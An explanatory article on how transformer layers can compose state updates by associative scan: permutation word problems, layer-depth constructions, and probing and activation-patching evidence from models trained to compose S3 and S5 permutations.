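# How transformers compose state updates across layers: associative scans and the depth they need

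## What is state tracking, and why is it awkward for a transformer?

State tracking is the task of working out what situation results from a series of changes. A person does it when following a shell game, and a program does it when reporting the value of a variable after a hundred assignments. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) defines the task for text as taking a passage that specifies a sequence of updates to some world and saying what that world is like after all of them. The architecture of transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, looks at first sight unfit for this task.

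Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row. We swap the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, then those in places 1 and 2 again, so the row goes from ABC to BAC to BCA to CBA. The order of the cups at any moment is the *state*, and the swaps are *updates*, labeled a_0, a_1 and a_2. The combined effect of the updates a_0 through a_t is the *prefix product* s_t, so s_0 is the first swap and s_2 is all three. Here, s_2 exchanges the outer cups. Because the starting order is fixed, the prefix product determines the state, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses s_t for both.

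The obvious way to follow the cups is one swap at a time. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write this as s_t = f(s_(t-1), x_t), where the new state s_t depends on the previous state s_(t-1) and the new input x_t. For the cups, x_t is the update a_t. This makes it seem that nothing useful can be done with a_t until s_(t-1) is available.

But an update is itself a function, and two functions can be combined without knowing the current state. "Swap places 1 and 2", for example, has a definite result for each of the six possible orders of the cups. For any row XYZ, a1 gives XZY and a2 turns that into ZXY, so together they move the last cup to the front. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about any machine with finitely many states. For a fixed input symbol, the step rule is a function from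 states to states, which a network can combine with the functions for neighbouring symbols.

The drawback is that functions take space to store. Each function needs one entry for every possible state, and there are 6^6 = 46,656 functions from six states to six states. The cups are an easy case because shuffling them produces only six of those functions, so a thousand combined swaps take no more space to store than one.

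### Permutations and their products

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. All the permutations of n objects, with the operation of doing one after another, form the symmetric group S_n. It has n! elements, so S3 has 6 and S5 has 120. Li and colleagues write a permutation as a string of digits. For example, 42315 sends the first object to place 4 and the fourth to place 1, and leaves the others where they are. If 12534 is applied next, it sends the object in place 3 to place 5, the one in place 4 to place 3, and the one in place 5 to place 4. The first object therefore goes to place 4 and then to place 3. Tracing all five objects through both steps gives 32514, which turns the row ABCDE into DBAEC.

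Here, the product a0a1 means apply a0 first, then a1, which is the order in which a model receives them. Many authors write this as a1 ∘ a0.

Composing permutations is *associative*: (ab)c = a(bc), so it doesn't matter which neighbours are merged first. With the cups, a0a1 moves the front cup to the back, and applying a2 after that turns ABC into CBA. Merging a1a2 first gives "last cup to the front", and applying that after a0 also produces CBA. Subtraction is not associative, since (9 − 5) − 2 is 2 but 9 − (5 − 2) is 6. Permutations are generally not *commutative*, meaning that ab can differ from ba. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while making the same swaps in the reverse order gives CAB. Addition is both associative and commutative, so a model that keeps a running sum can ignore the order of its inputs. A model that composes permutations can regroup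 its inputs but must keep them in order.

Reordering a sequence of permutations can change their product, but not the product's *parity*, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A permutation can be built from swaps in many ways, but the number is always even or always odd. The permutation 42315 is a single swap, so it is odd, while 12534 moves three objects in a cycle, which takes two swaps, so it is even. Parities add, with two odds making an even, so the product of these two permutations, 32514, is odd. Merrill and colleagues compare tracking parity to tracking a light switch, which each odd update flips and each even update leaves alone. The product of two even permutations is also even, so the 60 even permutations of five objects form a group, called A5. *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for model architectures, uses A5 with sequences of 128 permutations.

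The *word problem* of a group is to compute the product of a given sequence of its elements, called a "word". In Li and colleagues' version, the model receives a0, a1 and so on, and must output the prefix product at every step.

Researchers study permutations rather than recipes or chess mainly because of a theorem that Barrington published in 1986. He showed how to rewrite every problem in NC1, a large family that includes simulating any finite-state machine and evaluating Boolean expressions, as a product of permutations of five objects. Three objects are too few because S3, unlike S5 and A5, is solvable, meaning that it can be built up in steps from commutative groups. Merrill and colleagues translate permutations into chess by turning each element of S5 into a fixed series of moves that shuffles a rook and four queens. A system that can follow every such game, with moves given as start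 and target squares, can therefore also solve the word problem of S5.

These results concern how hard the problems are. Learning to compose permutations does not teach a model to perform Barrington's rewriting, and the model may handle a chess game in a quite different way.

Composing permutations is also a useful test in practice, because a model can't beat chance unless it uses every update. If each update is drawn uniformly at random from S5 and the model ignores just one, all 120 permutations are equally likely given the rest. With stories, a model can usually do better than chance from only part of the text.

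### One layer per update

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, and in permutation tasks each update is usually one token. Each token occupies a *position*, where the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each *layer* reads the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays available to later layers unless something removes it.

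Each layer of a transformer language model has an attention sublayer followed by a feedforward sublayer. At each position, the attention sublayer computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the position's vector. The feedforward sublayer then transforms the vector at each position separately.

All positions pass through layer 1 together, then through layer 2, and so on. This parallelism makes transformers fast to train, and it is also where the trouble with state comes from. Attention in layer l+1 works on what layer l left behind at the earlier positions. If a state first appears at position t−1 after layer l, position t can use it from layer l+1 on and no sooner. Applying the updates one by one therefore goes like this:

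| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a0 = s_0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| After layer 1 | s_0 | s_1 | a2 | a3 |
| After layer 2 | s_0 | s_1 | s_2 | a3 |
| After layer 3 | s_0 | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 |

Each new state sits one layer higher than the last, so the number of layers limits how many updates the network can track. A network with 12 layers gets as far as s_12, and a sequence of 100 updates would need 99 layers. In principle, a layer could look up the result of a longer run of updates in one step, but Liu and colleagues point out that the network's width then grows exponentially with the length of the run, unless the network exploits the structure of the task. For S5, a table covering every run of ten updates would need 120^10 entries, about 6 × 10^20.

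Some researchers concluded that transformers cannot do this kind of task. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) trained models to track a walker on a small grid through 100 random actions (step forward, turn left, turn right). The ordinary transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a version in which later positions could draw on the highest layers of earlier ones reached 100%. The researchers gave the same explanation as the table, that the state has to move up a layer with every update. They considered that a transformer might solve the whole sequence at once, but thought this would be hard because the effect of a step depends on a direction that is not yet known.

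That objection is weaker than it looks, because "step forward" has a definite effect for every combination of square and direction, including at the edges of the grid, so it can be combined with the next action before anyone knows where the walker is. The main difficulty is again the room needed to represent the combined effect, which grows steeply when the state has many parts. Fan and colleagues also tested 100-statement programs with three or five variables, on which the ordinary transformer scored 33.7% and 37.5% respectively. With 8 layers instead of 4, the scores were 47.4% and 29.1%. Low scores like these show that training did not find a good method, but one may still exist. Mozer and colleagues, who argue forcefully that depth is a problem, acknowledge that for some update rules a layer can compute a whole chain of steps as a single function.

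A more recent experiment better isolates the effect of the one-way flow. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, trained two-layer models on the S5 word problem with up to 16 updates. The ordinary transformer solved lengths up to 6 and did no better than chance from 12 on. Another model had the same depth and number of training steps, but its output at each position was fed into the bottom layer at the next position. It solved every length up to 16, so the missing route from high layers to low ones does matter. But the ordinary transformer still handled six updates with two layers, which is more than one update per layer, so it must have been doing something other than what the table describes.

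Ordinary transformers can send information from the top layer back to the first only by writing a token, which becomes part of the next input. Tirosh and colleagues put a token's capacity at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, and identifying one of 120 permutations takes only about 7. A model that writes out each intermediate state can therefore start each update from layer 1, but it has to write many tokens. This doesn't always work. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gave ten models five documents that each described 1,000 room swaps. Using written reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, while five models solved at most one.

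### Looking at the activations

A correct answer does not show how the model computed it, because applying updates one at a time gives the same product as merging them first. Researchers therefore examine the *activations*, the vectors the network computes at each position and layer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to recover some quantity from those vectors. The researcher freezes the model, collects its activations h at one layer, and trains the probe to predict a quantity such as the state by computing Wh + b and picking the option with the highest score. For S5 there are 120 options, so guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained such a classifier at every layer of a network without affecting the network. Keeping the probe simple matters more than usual here, because a powerful classifier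 that found the separate updates in the activations could learn to multiply them itself, and would then output a state that the model had never computed. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the model may not use it, and cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that didn't help with the model's task. If a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too weak to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

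*Activation patching* tests what the model *uses*. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the inputs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If activations copied from the Eiffel Tower run change the answer from Rome to Paris, they carried the information that decided it. For permutations, Li and colleagues change only the first update, a0, which changes the final state. They then rerun the altered sequence but restore the original activations at one layer for all positions up to t, which they call *prefix patching*. If the original answer returns, some of the restored activations still mattered at that layer. If the altered answer remains, whatever the model needed from a0 had already moved to later positions.

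Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying original activations into the altered run, as Li and colleagues do, shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it. In both directions, patching only traces the difference between the two inputs. If the replacement for a0 has the same parity as the original, the parity of every later state is the same in both runs, and the experiment cannot show where the model stores it.

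## How does an associative scan work, and how can layers carry it out?

An *associative scan* finds every prefix product of a sequence by merging neighbouring runs of updates, doubling their length each round. A *window product* is the combined effect of a run of consecutive updates. The run can start anywhere, so a2a3a4 is a window product but not a prefix product.

Write h(t, l) for the product at position t after round l, starting from h(t, 0) = a_t. Round l applies the rule

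h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)

at every position that has another position 2^(l−1) places before it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Round 1 merges each update with its predecessor into a window of two. Round 2 merges that window with the one ending two places earlier, which makes four, and round 3 reaches back four places and makes eight. The two windows always fit together without a gap or an overlap, because the earlier one ends at position t − 2^(l−1) and the later one begins at the next position. Near the start of the sequence the earlier window may contain fewer updates. The merged window then runs all the way from a0 to a_t, which makes it the prefix product s_t. Position t reaches s_t in round log2(t+1), rounded up, so n updates take log2 n rounds, rounded up.

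Li and colleagues sketch the same rule as part of a transformer mechanism that resembles a scan across layers, which they call the *associative algorithm* (AA). Their stopping condition doesn't round log2(t+1) up to a whole number, so it is exact only when t+1 is a power of two. At position 2, for example, log2 3 is about 1.58, so the rule as printed stops after round 1 with a1a2, but a second round is needed to include a0.

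### Eight updates in three rounds

For the row of cups ABC from earlier, let r move the front cup to the back, and let f swap the cups in places 1 and 2. Doing r three times or f twice gives e, the permutation that changes nothing. The six elements of S3 are e, r, r², f, rf and r²f. Both fr and r²f turn ABC into ACB, so fr = r²f, and therefore fr² = rf. With these two identities, we can move every f to the right-hand end of a product and simplify.

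Let the updates be r, f, r, r, f, r, f, r. Applying them one at a time gives the prefix products r, rf, f, r²f, r², e, f, r²f. The scan gets there like this:

| Position | Update | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Row of cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | r | r | r | BCA |
| 1 | f | rf | rf | rf | CBA |
| 2 | r | r²f | f | f | BAC |
| 3 | r | r² | r²f | r²f | ACB |
| 4 | f | rf | r | r² | CAB |
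| 5 | r | r²f | rf | e | ABC |
| 6 | f | rf | e | f | BAC |
| 7 | r | r²f | e | r²f | ACB |

The column for round 3 matches the prefix products at all eight positions. Position 7, for example, starts with r. Round 1 multiplies it on the left by the f at position 6, which gives fr = r²f. Round 2 multiplies that on the left by the r²f at position 5, which gives (r²f)(r²f) = r²(fr²)f = r²(rf)f = e. Round 3 multiplies that on the left by the r²f at position 3, which gives r²f · e = r²f.

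The earlier window must go on the left. At position 4 in round 2, the correct product is (r²f)(rf) = r, whereas the reverse order, (rf)(r²f), would give r².

Until the last round, the later positions hold the combined effect of recent updates rather than states. Positions 6 and 7 both hold e after round 2, because the last four updates cancel out in each case, but the rows at those two moments are BAC and ACB. The actual row can be computed only once the product of the earlier updates arrives.

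### More work, fewer rounds

The method is much older than the transformer. Ladner and Fischer (1980) studied the general problem in *Parallel prefix computation*, and Hillis and Steele (1986), in *Data Parallel Algorithms*, described the version above for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. In one of their examples, a list holds a checkbook's opening balance followed by each deposit and check, so its partial sums give all the later balances. With one processor per number, the scan computes these balances in parallel by doing additions that a serial program would not need. Hillis and Steele note that the calculation looks inherently serial, because the first k numbers seem to have to be added before number k+1. They also wrote the earlier term first in each addition, so that the same program works for operations that are associative but not commutative,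 such as matrix multiplication.

In round l, all but the first 2^(l−1) positions perform a merge. Eight updates therefore take 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 merges, whereas applying them one at a time takes 7. For n updates, where n is a power of two, the total is n·log2 n − n + 1.

In 1990, Blelloch published a scan that needs fewer operations. In *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*, Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe it as two sweeps. The upward sweep merges non-overlapping pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one product covers the whole sequence. The downward sweep passes each block the product of everything before it. The block's left half receives this product unchanged, and its right half receives it multiplied by the left half's product.

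In the cup example, the block of positions 4 to 7 receives a0a1a2a3 = r²f. Its right half, positions 6 and 7, receives r²f · a4a5 = (r²f)(r²f) = e. Position 7 then receives e · a6 = f, which is s_6, the state just before its own update. The two sweeps together take 2(n − 1) merges, but about twice as many rounds:

| Updates | One at a time | Hillis and Steele | Blelloch's two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
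| 8 | 7 merges, 7 rounds | 17 merges, 3 rounds | 14 merges, 6 rounds |
| 1,024 | 1,023 merges, 1,023 rounds | 9,217 merges, 10 rounds | 2,046 merges, 20 rounds |
| 65,536 | 65,535 merges, 65,535 rounds | 983,041 merges, 16 rounds | 131,070 merges, 32 rounds |

The two-sweep version suits most computers because it wastes little work. In a transformer, however, every layer runs at every position whether or not there is anything to merge there, so skipping merges saves no work, and each extra round requires at least one more layer.

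### One round as one layer

A transformer layer can apply the rule for h(t, l) by dividing the work between its attention and feedforward sublayers. Suppose the vector at each position t encodes the window product h(t, l−1). An attention head at position t puts nearly all its weight on position t − 2^(l−1) and copies the product stored there. The scan uses only current and earlier positions, so it works with attention that cannot look ahead. After the copy, the vector at position t contains both factors, and the feedforward sublayer computes their product.

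The simplest way to multiply two group elements is with a lookup table that has one hidden unit for each possible pair. That takes 36 units for S3, 3,600 for A5 and 14,400 for S5. The feedforward sublayer uses the same weights at every position, so one table works for the whole sequence. Only the distance that attention reaches back has to change from layer to layer.

With a second attention head attending further back, a layer could merge three windows at once and triple the window length, although a full table for S5 would then need 120³ = 1,728,000 entries. The base-2 logarithm is therefore the depth of pairwise merging, and a wide enough network can use fewer layers on short sequences. The two-layer transformer that Tirosh and colleagues trained on S5 probably did something similar, since it solved sequences of six updates and two rounds of doubling cover only four.

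### Liu and colleagues' construction

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run such a scan for any machine with finitely many states, including machines whose updates cannot be undone. Let |Q| be the number of states and T the length of the input. Their Theorem 1 gives a transformer with these dimensions:

- depth: log2 T layers, rounded up
- embedding dimension (the length of the vector at each position): 2|Q| + 2
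- feedforward width: |Q|² + |Q|

The embedding has room for two maps, each written as a list of |Q| numbers, plus two numbers for the position. Entry q of a list is the state that the map sends q to. Li and colleagues' digit strings for permutations are lists of this kind. To follow 42315 with 12534, we use each digit of the first string as a position in the second. The first digit is 4, and the fourth digit of 12534 is 3, so the result begins with 3. Doing the same for the other digits gives 32514, the same product as in the earlier example.

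A network has to do this lookup with sums and thresholds. In Liu and colleagues' proof, the feedforward sublayer first computes an indicator for every pair of states q and q′, which is 1 if the first map sends q to q′ and 0 otherwise. It then needs the second map's entry for q′, but only where the indicator is 1. For each pair it computes

|Q| · (indicator) + (second map's entry for q′) − |Q|

and replaces negative results with 0. With the indicator at 1, the two |Q| terms cancel and the entry comes through. With the indicator at 0, the result is at most 0, since no entry exceeds |Q|. In the example above, the first digit contributes 5 + 3 − 5 = 3 for q′ = 4 and 0 for every other q′, and adding these up gives 3.

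Attention finds the right partner by treating position as an angle. Position t sits at angle πt/T on a circle, and in layer l one head turns this angle back by π·2^(l−1)/T to match the position 2^(l−1) places earlier. A second head keeps the position's own map. Neighbouring positions are very close together on the circle when T is large, and ordinary attention gives every visible position some weight, so each head's output mixes maps from several positions. The proof therefore lets the attention parameters grow somewhat faster than T, which brings the output close enough to a single position's map for the feedforward sublayer to round away the error.

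The theorem gives an embedding dimension of 12 and a feedforward width of 30 for |Q| = 5, and 242 and 14,520 for |Q| = 120. The proof uses a wider layer than the theorem states, because it builds each indicator from four units. Its first hidden layer has 4|Q|² + |Q| units, which is 105 for five states and 57,720 for 120. Both widths grow quadratically with |Q|.

We can describe shuffles of five objects with |Q| = 120, by taking the full order of the objects as the state, or with |Q| = 5, by taking the place of a single object. With five states, the theorem as stated tracks only that object, because the construction puts "go to the starting state" in front of the sequence. But the five-entry list for a permutation already determines where every object goes, so if we put the identity in front instead, the same network with 12 numbers per position computes the whole permutation. The size of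 the network needed for a scan therefore depends largely on how it represents its maps.

### Making it work in a more ordinary transformer

The construction differs from a standard transformer in several ways. It adds T padding positions in front of the input, though Liu and colleagues say a slightly more complicated feedforward network could replace them. Its feedforward sublayers have two hidden layers instead of the usual one. It removes the residual connections, which add each layer's output to the existing vector, so a new window product replaces the old one. Each input length also needs its own weights, because the angles and the sharpness of attention depend on T.

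The dependence on length is the most serious of these, because the theorem provides a separate network for 100 updates and for 1,000 and does not establish whether one network could handle both. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses the same weights for every length. It builds a *looped transformer*, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs. This version also keeps the residual connections and needs no special positional encoding beyond a way to recognize the first token.

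Keeping the residual connections makes the scan harder to implement, because a layer can only add to the stream. An old window product stays there until a later layer adds its negative. In a loop, the next pass reads from the same part of the vector and would mix the old product with the new one. Merrill and Sabharwal use several layers per pass to clear and rewrite these values.

Their theorem concerns regular languages, the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognize. To recognize one, the network multiplies the maps of all the symbols and checks whether the result leads from the starting state to an accepting one. It multiplies them in a binary tree, starting with every position active. In each pass, every second active position multiplies its product by that of the active position before it, and the others become inactive. A special token at the end of the string collects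 products that would otherwise be lost when the length is not a power of two.

With the first seven updates of the cup example, position 6 has no partner in the first pass, so the end token picks up a6 = f. In the second pass, a4a5 = r²f is left over, and the end token puts it in front of f to get r²f · f = r². Finally, it puts a0a1a2a3 = r²f in front of r² to get s_6 = r²f · r² = f.

This tree computes the product of the whole string at the end token, but not the prefix product at every position. In Hillis and Steele's terms, it is a parallel sum, which leaves most processors idle, while a scan uses those processors to compute the partial sums. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed set of weights can find the final state for an input of any length, but it does not directly cover the version of the word problem where the model outputs every s_t.

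The repairs require extra layers. The network runs a loop of 8 layers log2 n times, rounded up, followed by 9 more layers. Most of the loop's layers determine which positions stay active. Each position counts the active positions up to and including itself and stays active if the count is even. Finding the remainder after division by two takes 7 layers. If the weights may depend on the input length, a single layer can do this, and the whole network needs only 4 · log2 n + 5 layers, again rounding the logarithm up.

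| Updates | One update per layer | Liu and colleagues | Merrill and Sabharwal, weights depend on length | Merrill and Sabharwal, one set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 33 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 33 | 65 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 45 | 89 |

With these overheads, the tree doesn't save layers on short inputs. If a transformer can apply one update per layer, the 4-layer version uses fewer layers only for 27 or more updates. The 8-layer loop uses fewer for 59 to 64 updates and for 67 or more.

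Merrill and Sabharwal write in their introduction that a 32-layer transformer can handle strings of up to 107 tokens and an 80-layer one up to about 440,000. They seem not to have rounded the number of doublings down to a whole number. A 32-layer network has room for six doublings, or 64 tokens, and an 80-layer network has room for 18, or 262,144 tokens.

The proof still makes the idealized assumptions that attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions and that numerical precision grows slowly with input length. Both constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds similar ones or how many layers trained models need.

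### The price of storing maps

A scan merges windows before their starting states are known, so it has to store each window's whole map from starting state to ending state. A model that applies updates one at a time stores only the current state.

Hillis and Steele describe this extra computation in a program that splits computer code into words and symbols. Their machine has nine states, such as "inside a quoted string" and "at the start of a word". If the characters Y"+ appear in the middle of a line, the plus sign is quoted text if the quotation mark opens a string, and an operator if the mark closes one. A processor that has only these three characters cannot determine which case applies, so it stores the outcome for all nine starting states. Merging two such lists takes nine lookups, whereas the serial program does one lookup per character. Hillis and Steele accept much more computation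 per character in exchange for a running time that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

With five states there are 5^5 = 3,125 possible maps, of which 120 are permutations. Identifying one of these maps takes 12 bits, compared with three for a state. How much this enlarges the network depends on how it composes maps. Merrill and Sabharwal use a lookup table over pairs of maps, which would have nearly 10 million entries for all 3,125. Liu and colleagues compose maps entry by entry and need a width of only 30 according to their theorem, or 105 by the count in their proof.

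Lists do not help when the number of states is very large. A program with ten variables, each holding a digit, has 10^10 states, so the list for a single map would contain ten billion numbers.

Some updates still have short descriptions when combined. If every statement in the program either sets a variable to a fixed digit or copies one variable into another, then after any number of statements each variable holds either a fixed digit or the original value of some variable. The combined update can therefore be described with ten short entries, one per variable. Conditional statements can make the description longer, because the combined effect may depend on which branches the program took, and the number of cases can grow with every merge.

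Some arithmetic updates also combine compactly. The update "triple the number and add 1" followed by "double it and add 5" is the same as "multiply by 6 and add 7". Two numbers are enough to describe any sequence of such updates, whatever the starting value. Yau and colleagues give the general form, s_t = E_t s_(t−1) + f_t, where the state may be a vector and E_t a matrix. Applying (E1, f1) and then (E2, f2) is the same as applying (E2E1, E2f1 + f2). They show that many recent alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and several forms of linear attention, update their memory in this way, which is why a scan can process a whole training sequence in parallel. The combined update still takes more numbers to describe than the state does. For a vector of 100 numbers and an unrestricted matrix, it takes 10,100 numbers, although many of these architectures use restricted matrices, such as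 diagonal ones.

Multiplying matrices of whole numbers can also produce entries that grow without limit as windows get longer, which makes them harder to handle. Merrill and Sabharwal prove their result for matrices from a fixed finite set. They leave open whether a transformer of logarithmic depth can multiply a chain of matrices with arbitrary whole-number entries.

Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM pass their memory through a nonlinear function at every step, and two such steps do not generally combine into one step of the same form. Yau and colleagues state that no circuit whose depth grows more slowly than the sequence length can compute all the outputs of such a network. Taken literally, this is too strong for a network running on a real computer, which has finitely many states, so Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to it. But a memory of 128 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^2048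 possible states, and the theorem requires a vector with more than twice that many entries.

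## How do transformers trained to compose permutations do it?

Li and colleagues trained language models to compose permutations and compared their activations with what four possible methods would produce. The results suggest that the models merge updates in some way, because the effect of the first update moves across the sequence in steps that grow with each layer, much as in an associative scan. Some models use merging to compute the whole state (AA), while others compute its parity in early layers and use merging for the rest (PAA). There is strong evidence that the models don't apply the updates one at a time, but weaker evidence about exactly how they merge them, because the experiments trace where information travels and not how it is represented.

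### The models and their training

Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for each of S3 and S5, and used 90% for training and 10% for analysis. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model that the research group EleutherAI had already trained on ordinary text. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and several GPT-2 models, some from pretrained weights and some from random ones.

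At every position t, the model outputs a probability for each possible state. Training minimizes

−Σ log p(s_t | a0 … a_t), summed over t = 0 to 99,

so a single sequence provides 100 training examples, one for each prefix. Twenty passes over 900,000 sequences in batches of 128 amount to about 140,000 training steps. Memorizing whole sequences would not help, since even S3 has about 6.5 × 10^77 sequences of this length. On sequences held back from training, the models were almost always right up to roughly the training length.

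### Four candidate methods

The *sequential algorithm* applies one update per layer. The *parallel algorithm* finds every state in a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length. A parallel algorithm exists for S3, but probably not for S5. The *associative algorithm* (AA) is the doubling scan, with one round per layer. The *parity-associative algorithm* finds the parity of each state in a fixed number of layers and merges the remaining information, the "parity complement", with a doubling scan, as AA does. Li and colleagues deliberately do not specify how a network would multiply two complements.

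Each method should leave a different trace, or "signature", in prefix patching and in probes. T is the number of updates:

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the original answer | States a probe can read after layer l | Parities a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer after each layer | About l/T of them | Rising in a straight line, or at chance throughout |
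| Parallel (S3 only) | Short up to a fixed layer, then the whole sequence | All, after a fixed layer | All, after a fixed layer |
| AA | About twice as long after each layer | About 2^l/T of them | Rising exponentially, or at chance throughout |
| PAA | Same parity: as for AA. Opposite parity: the whole sequence, once the model has computed the parity | A share that grows exponentially | All, after a fixed layer |

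For 100 updates, a probe on a sequential model could read about 12% of the states after layer 12. On an AA model it could read about 64% after layer 6 and all of them after layer 7.

In the patching experiment, two inputs have the same parity if their final states do, and opposite parity otherwise. Pairs with the same parity show only how the model handles the complement.

### Following the first update

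The eight updates r, f, r, r, f, r, f, r from the cup example have the product r²f, which gives the row ACB. If we replace the first r with e, the product becomes rf and the row becomes CBA. Prefix patching measures how much of the original run we have to copy into the altered one to get ACB back.

In a scan, round 1 leaves e instead of r at position 0, and f instead of rf at position 1. Restoring only position 0 after this round doesn't change the final answer, because position 7 will draw only on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Restoring positions 0 and 1 brings back ACB. After round 2, bringing back ACB requires restoring positions 0 to 3, and after round 3, all eight. In a sequential model, it would require restoring positions 0 and 1 after layer 1, 0 to 2 after layer 2, and 0 to 3 after layer 3.

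A real network may move only part of the way back to its original answer, so Li and colleagues use a graded measure, the *normalized logit difference* (NLD). Let x be the original sequence and x′ the altered one, and let y and y′ be the model's most probable answers to them. For any run of the model, LD = log p(y) − log p(y′) measures how strongly it favours y over y′. Then

NLD = [LD(x′ with patch) − LD(x′)] / [LD(x) − LD(x′)].

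An NLD of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original odds of y against y′. If y is 1,000 times as likely as y′ in the original run, y′ is 1,000 times as likely as y in the altered run, and the two are equally likely in the patched run, the NLD is 0.5.

At an NLD of 0.5, both answers may have become unlikely, so y does not necessarily have a probability of one half. In PAA models, if a patch restores the complement but not the parity, the most probable answer should be a third state, with the complement from one run and the parity from the other. Li and colleagues find that, in the layers where a patch restores only the complement, these models do answer with a state of the wrong parity.

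### What the experiments found

On both S3 and S5, the prefix that Li and colleagues can restore without any effect grows exponentially longer with depth. In AA models, this holds whether or not the two inputs lead to states of the same parity. In PAA models, it holds for pairs with the same parity, but pairs with opposite parity show a sudden change in early layers. The patterns varied little across 200 pairs of S3 inputs.

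None of the models tested matched the sequential or the fully parallel signature. The lack of a parallel signature is informative for S3, where the models used more layers for later states even though a method with a fixed number of layers was available.

Two further experiments delete activations by replacing them with zeros. In the first, Li and colleagues delete everything from position t up to the second-to-last position and measure how much of the original preference the model loses. They spare the last position because it holds what the model has accumulated so far. The length of the stretch they can delete without affecting the answer grows exponentially with depth.

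The second experiment deletes one position at a time by replacing its vector with zeros. In the early layers, every position matters. In deeper layers, the positions that matter are increasingly far apart, and in the last layers no single deletion has much effect on the answer. The sequential algorithm would give a different result, because every update the model had not yet applied would still be at its own position, and deleting any of them would change the answer. However, the model does not normally produce an all-zero vector, so a deletion can also do harm just because the vector is unusual.

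The attention weights provide a third kind of evidence. Li and colleagues draw a line from an earlier position to a later one if three conditions hold:

- some head at the later position puts more than 0.95 of its attention on the earlier one
- the earlier position is among the three that the later one attends to most
- the later position is among the ten that attend most to the earlier one

The researchers keep only the lines that lead to the final position in the last layer. In three sample sequences from an AA model, these lines form trees that reach further back with each layer, but the trees have redundant branches and crossings. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap and that some are also used for predictions at earlier positions.

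This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In an exact scan, each position attends to only one earlier position per layer, and the lines leading to the final answer form a single tree without crossings, even though the network also computes all the other states. The extra lines therefore need another explanation, such as several copies of the same computation. Attention weights can't confirm this, because they show which positions a head attends to but not what it copies from them. The threshold of 0.95 also leaves out any head that spreads its attention over several positions.

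In the published version of the paper, Li and colleagues add a test in which the updates are written instructions, such as "swap positions 2 and 3". The models again ignored exponentially longer prefixes in deeper layers. But the researchers still trained these models on artificial sequences. For more realistic text, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that models gather the relevant information at the last token instead of building up states step by step.

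### Which other methods would fit?

In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), a news article about the research, Li concludes that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan". The paper itself makes a weaker claim, that the signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient". A model running the algorithm would show them, but a model doing something else might too. The paper also says that the real mechanism probably depends on features of the input that the four algorithms ignore.

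Accuracy alone already counts against the sequential algorithm. With one update per layer, a 12-layer model would have to guess the last 87 states. Finishing in time would take about eight updates per layer, too many for a lookup table on S5. The activations are more useful for choosing among the methods that do fit into 12 layers, and there are several. Four of the methods would have computed this many of the 100 states after each layer:

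| After layer | One update per layer | Doubling | Tripling | Doubling up to 16, then one window per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 81 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 100 | 32 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 100 | 48 |
| 7 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The method in the last column first builds windows of 16 updates, then applies the windows to the state one after another. It needs ten layers for 100 updates, so success at that length doesn't rule it out. Transformers do learn mixed methods on other tasks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studies a model that finds paths through a tree. The model works back from the goal one step per layer, but for longer paths it also copies in stretches of path that it has assembled at other positions. When the researchers interfered with those stretches after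 layer 4, paths of up to four steps were unaffected and paths of five steps were barely affected, but longer paths depended on the stretches.

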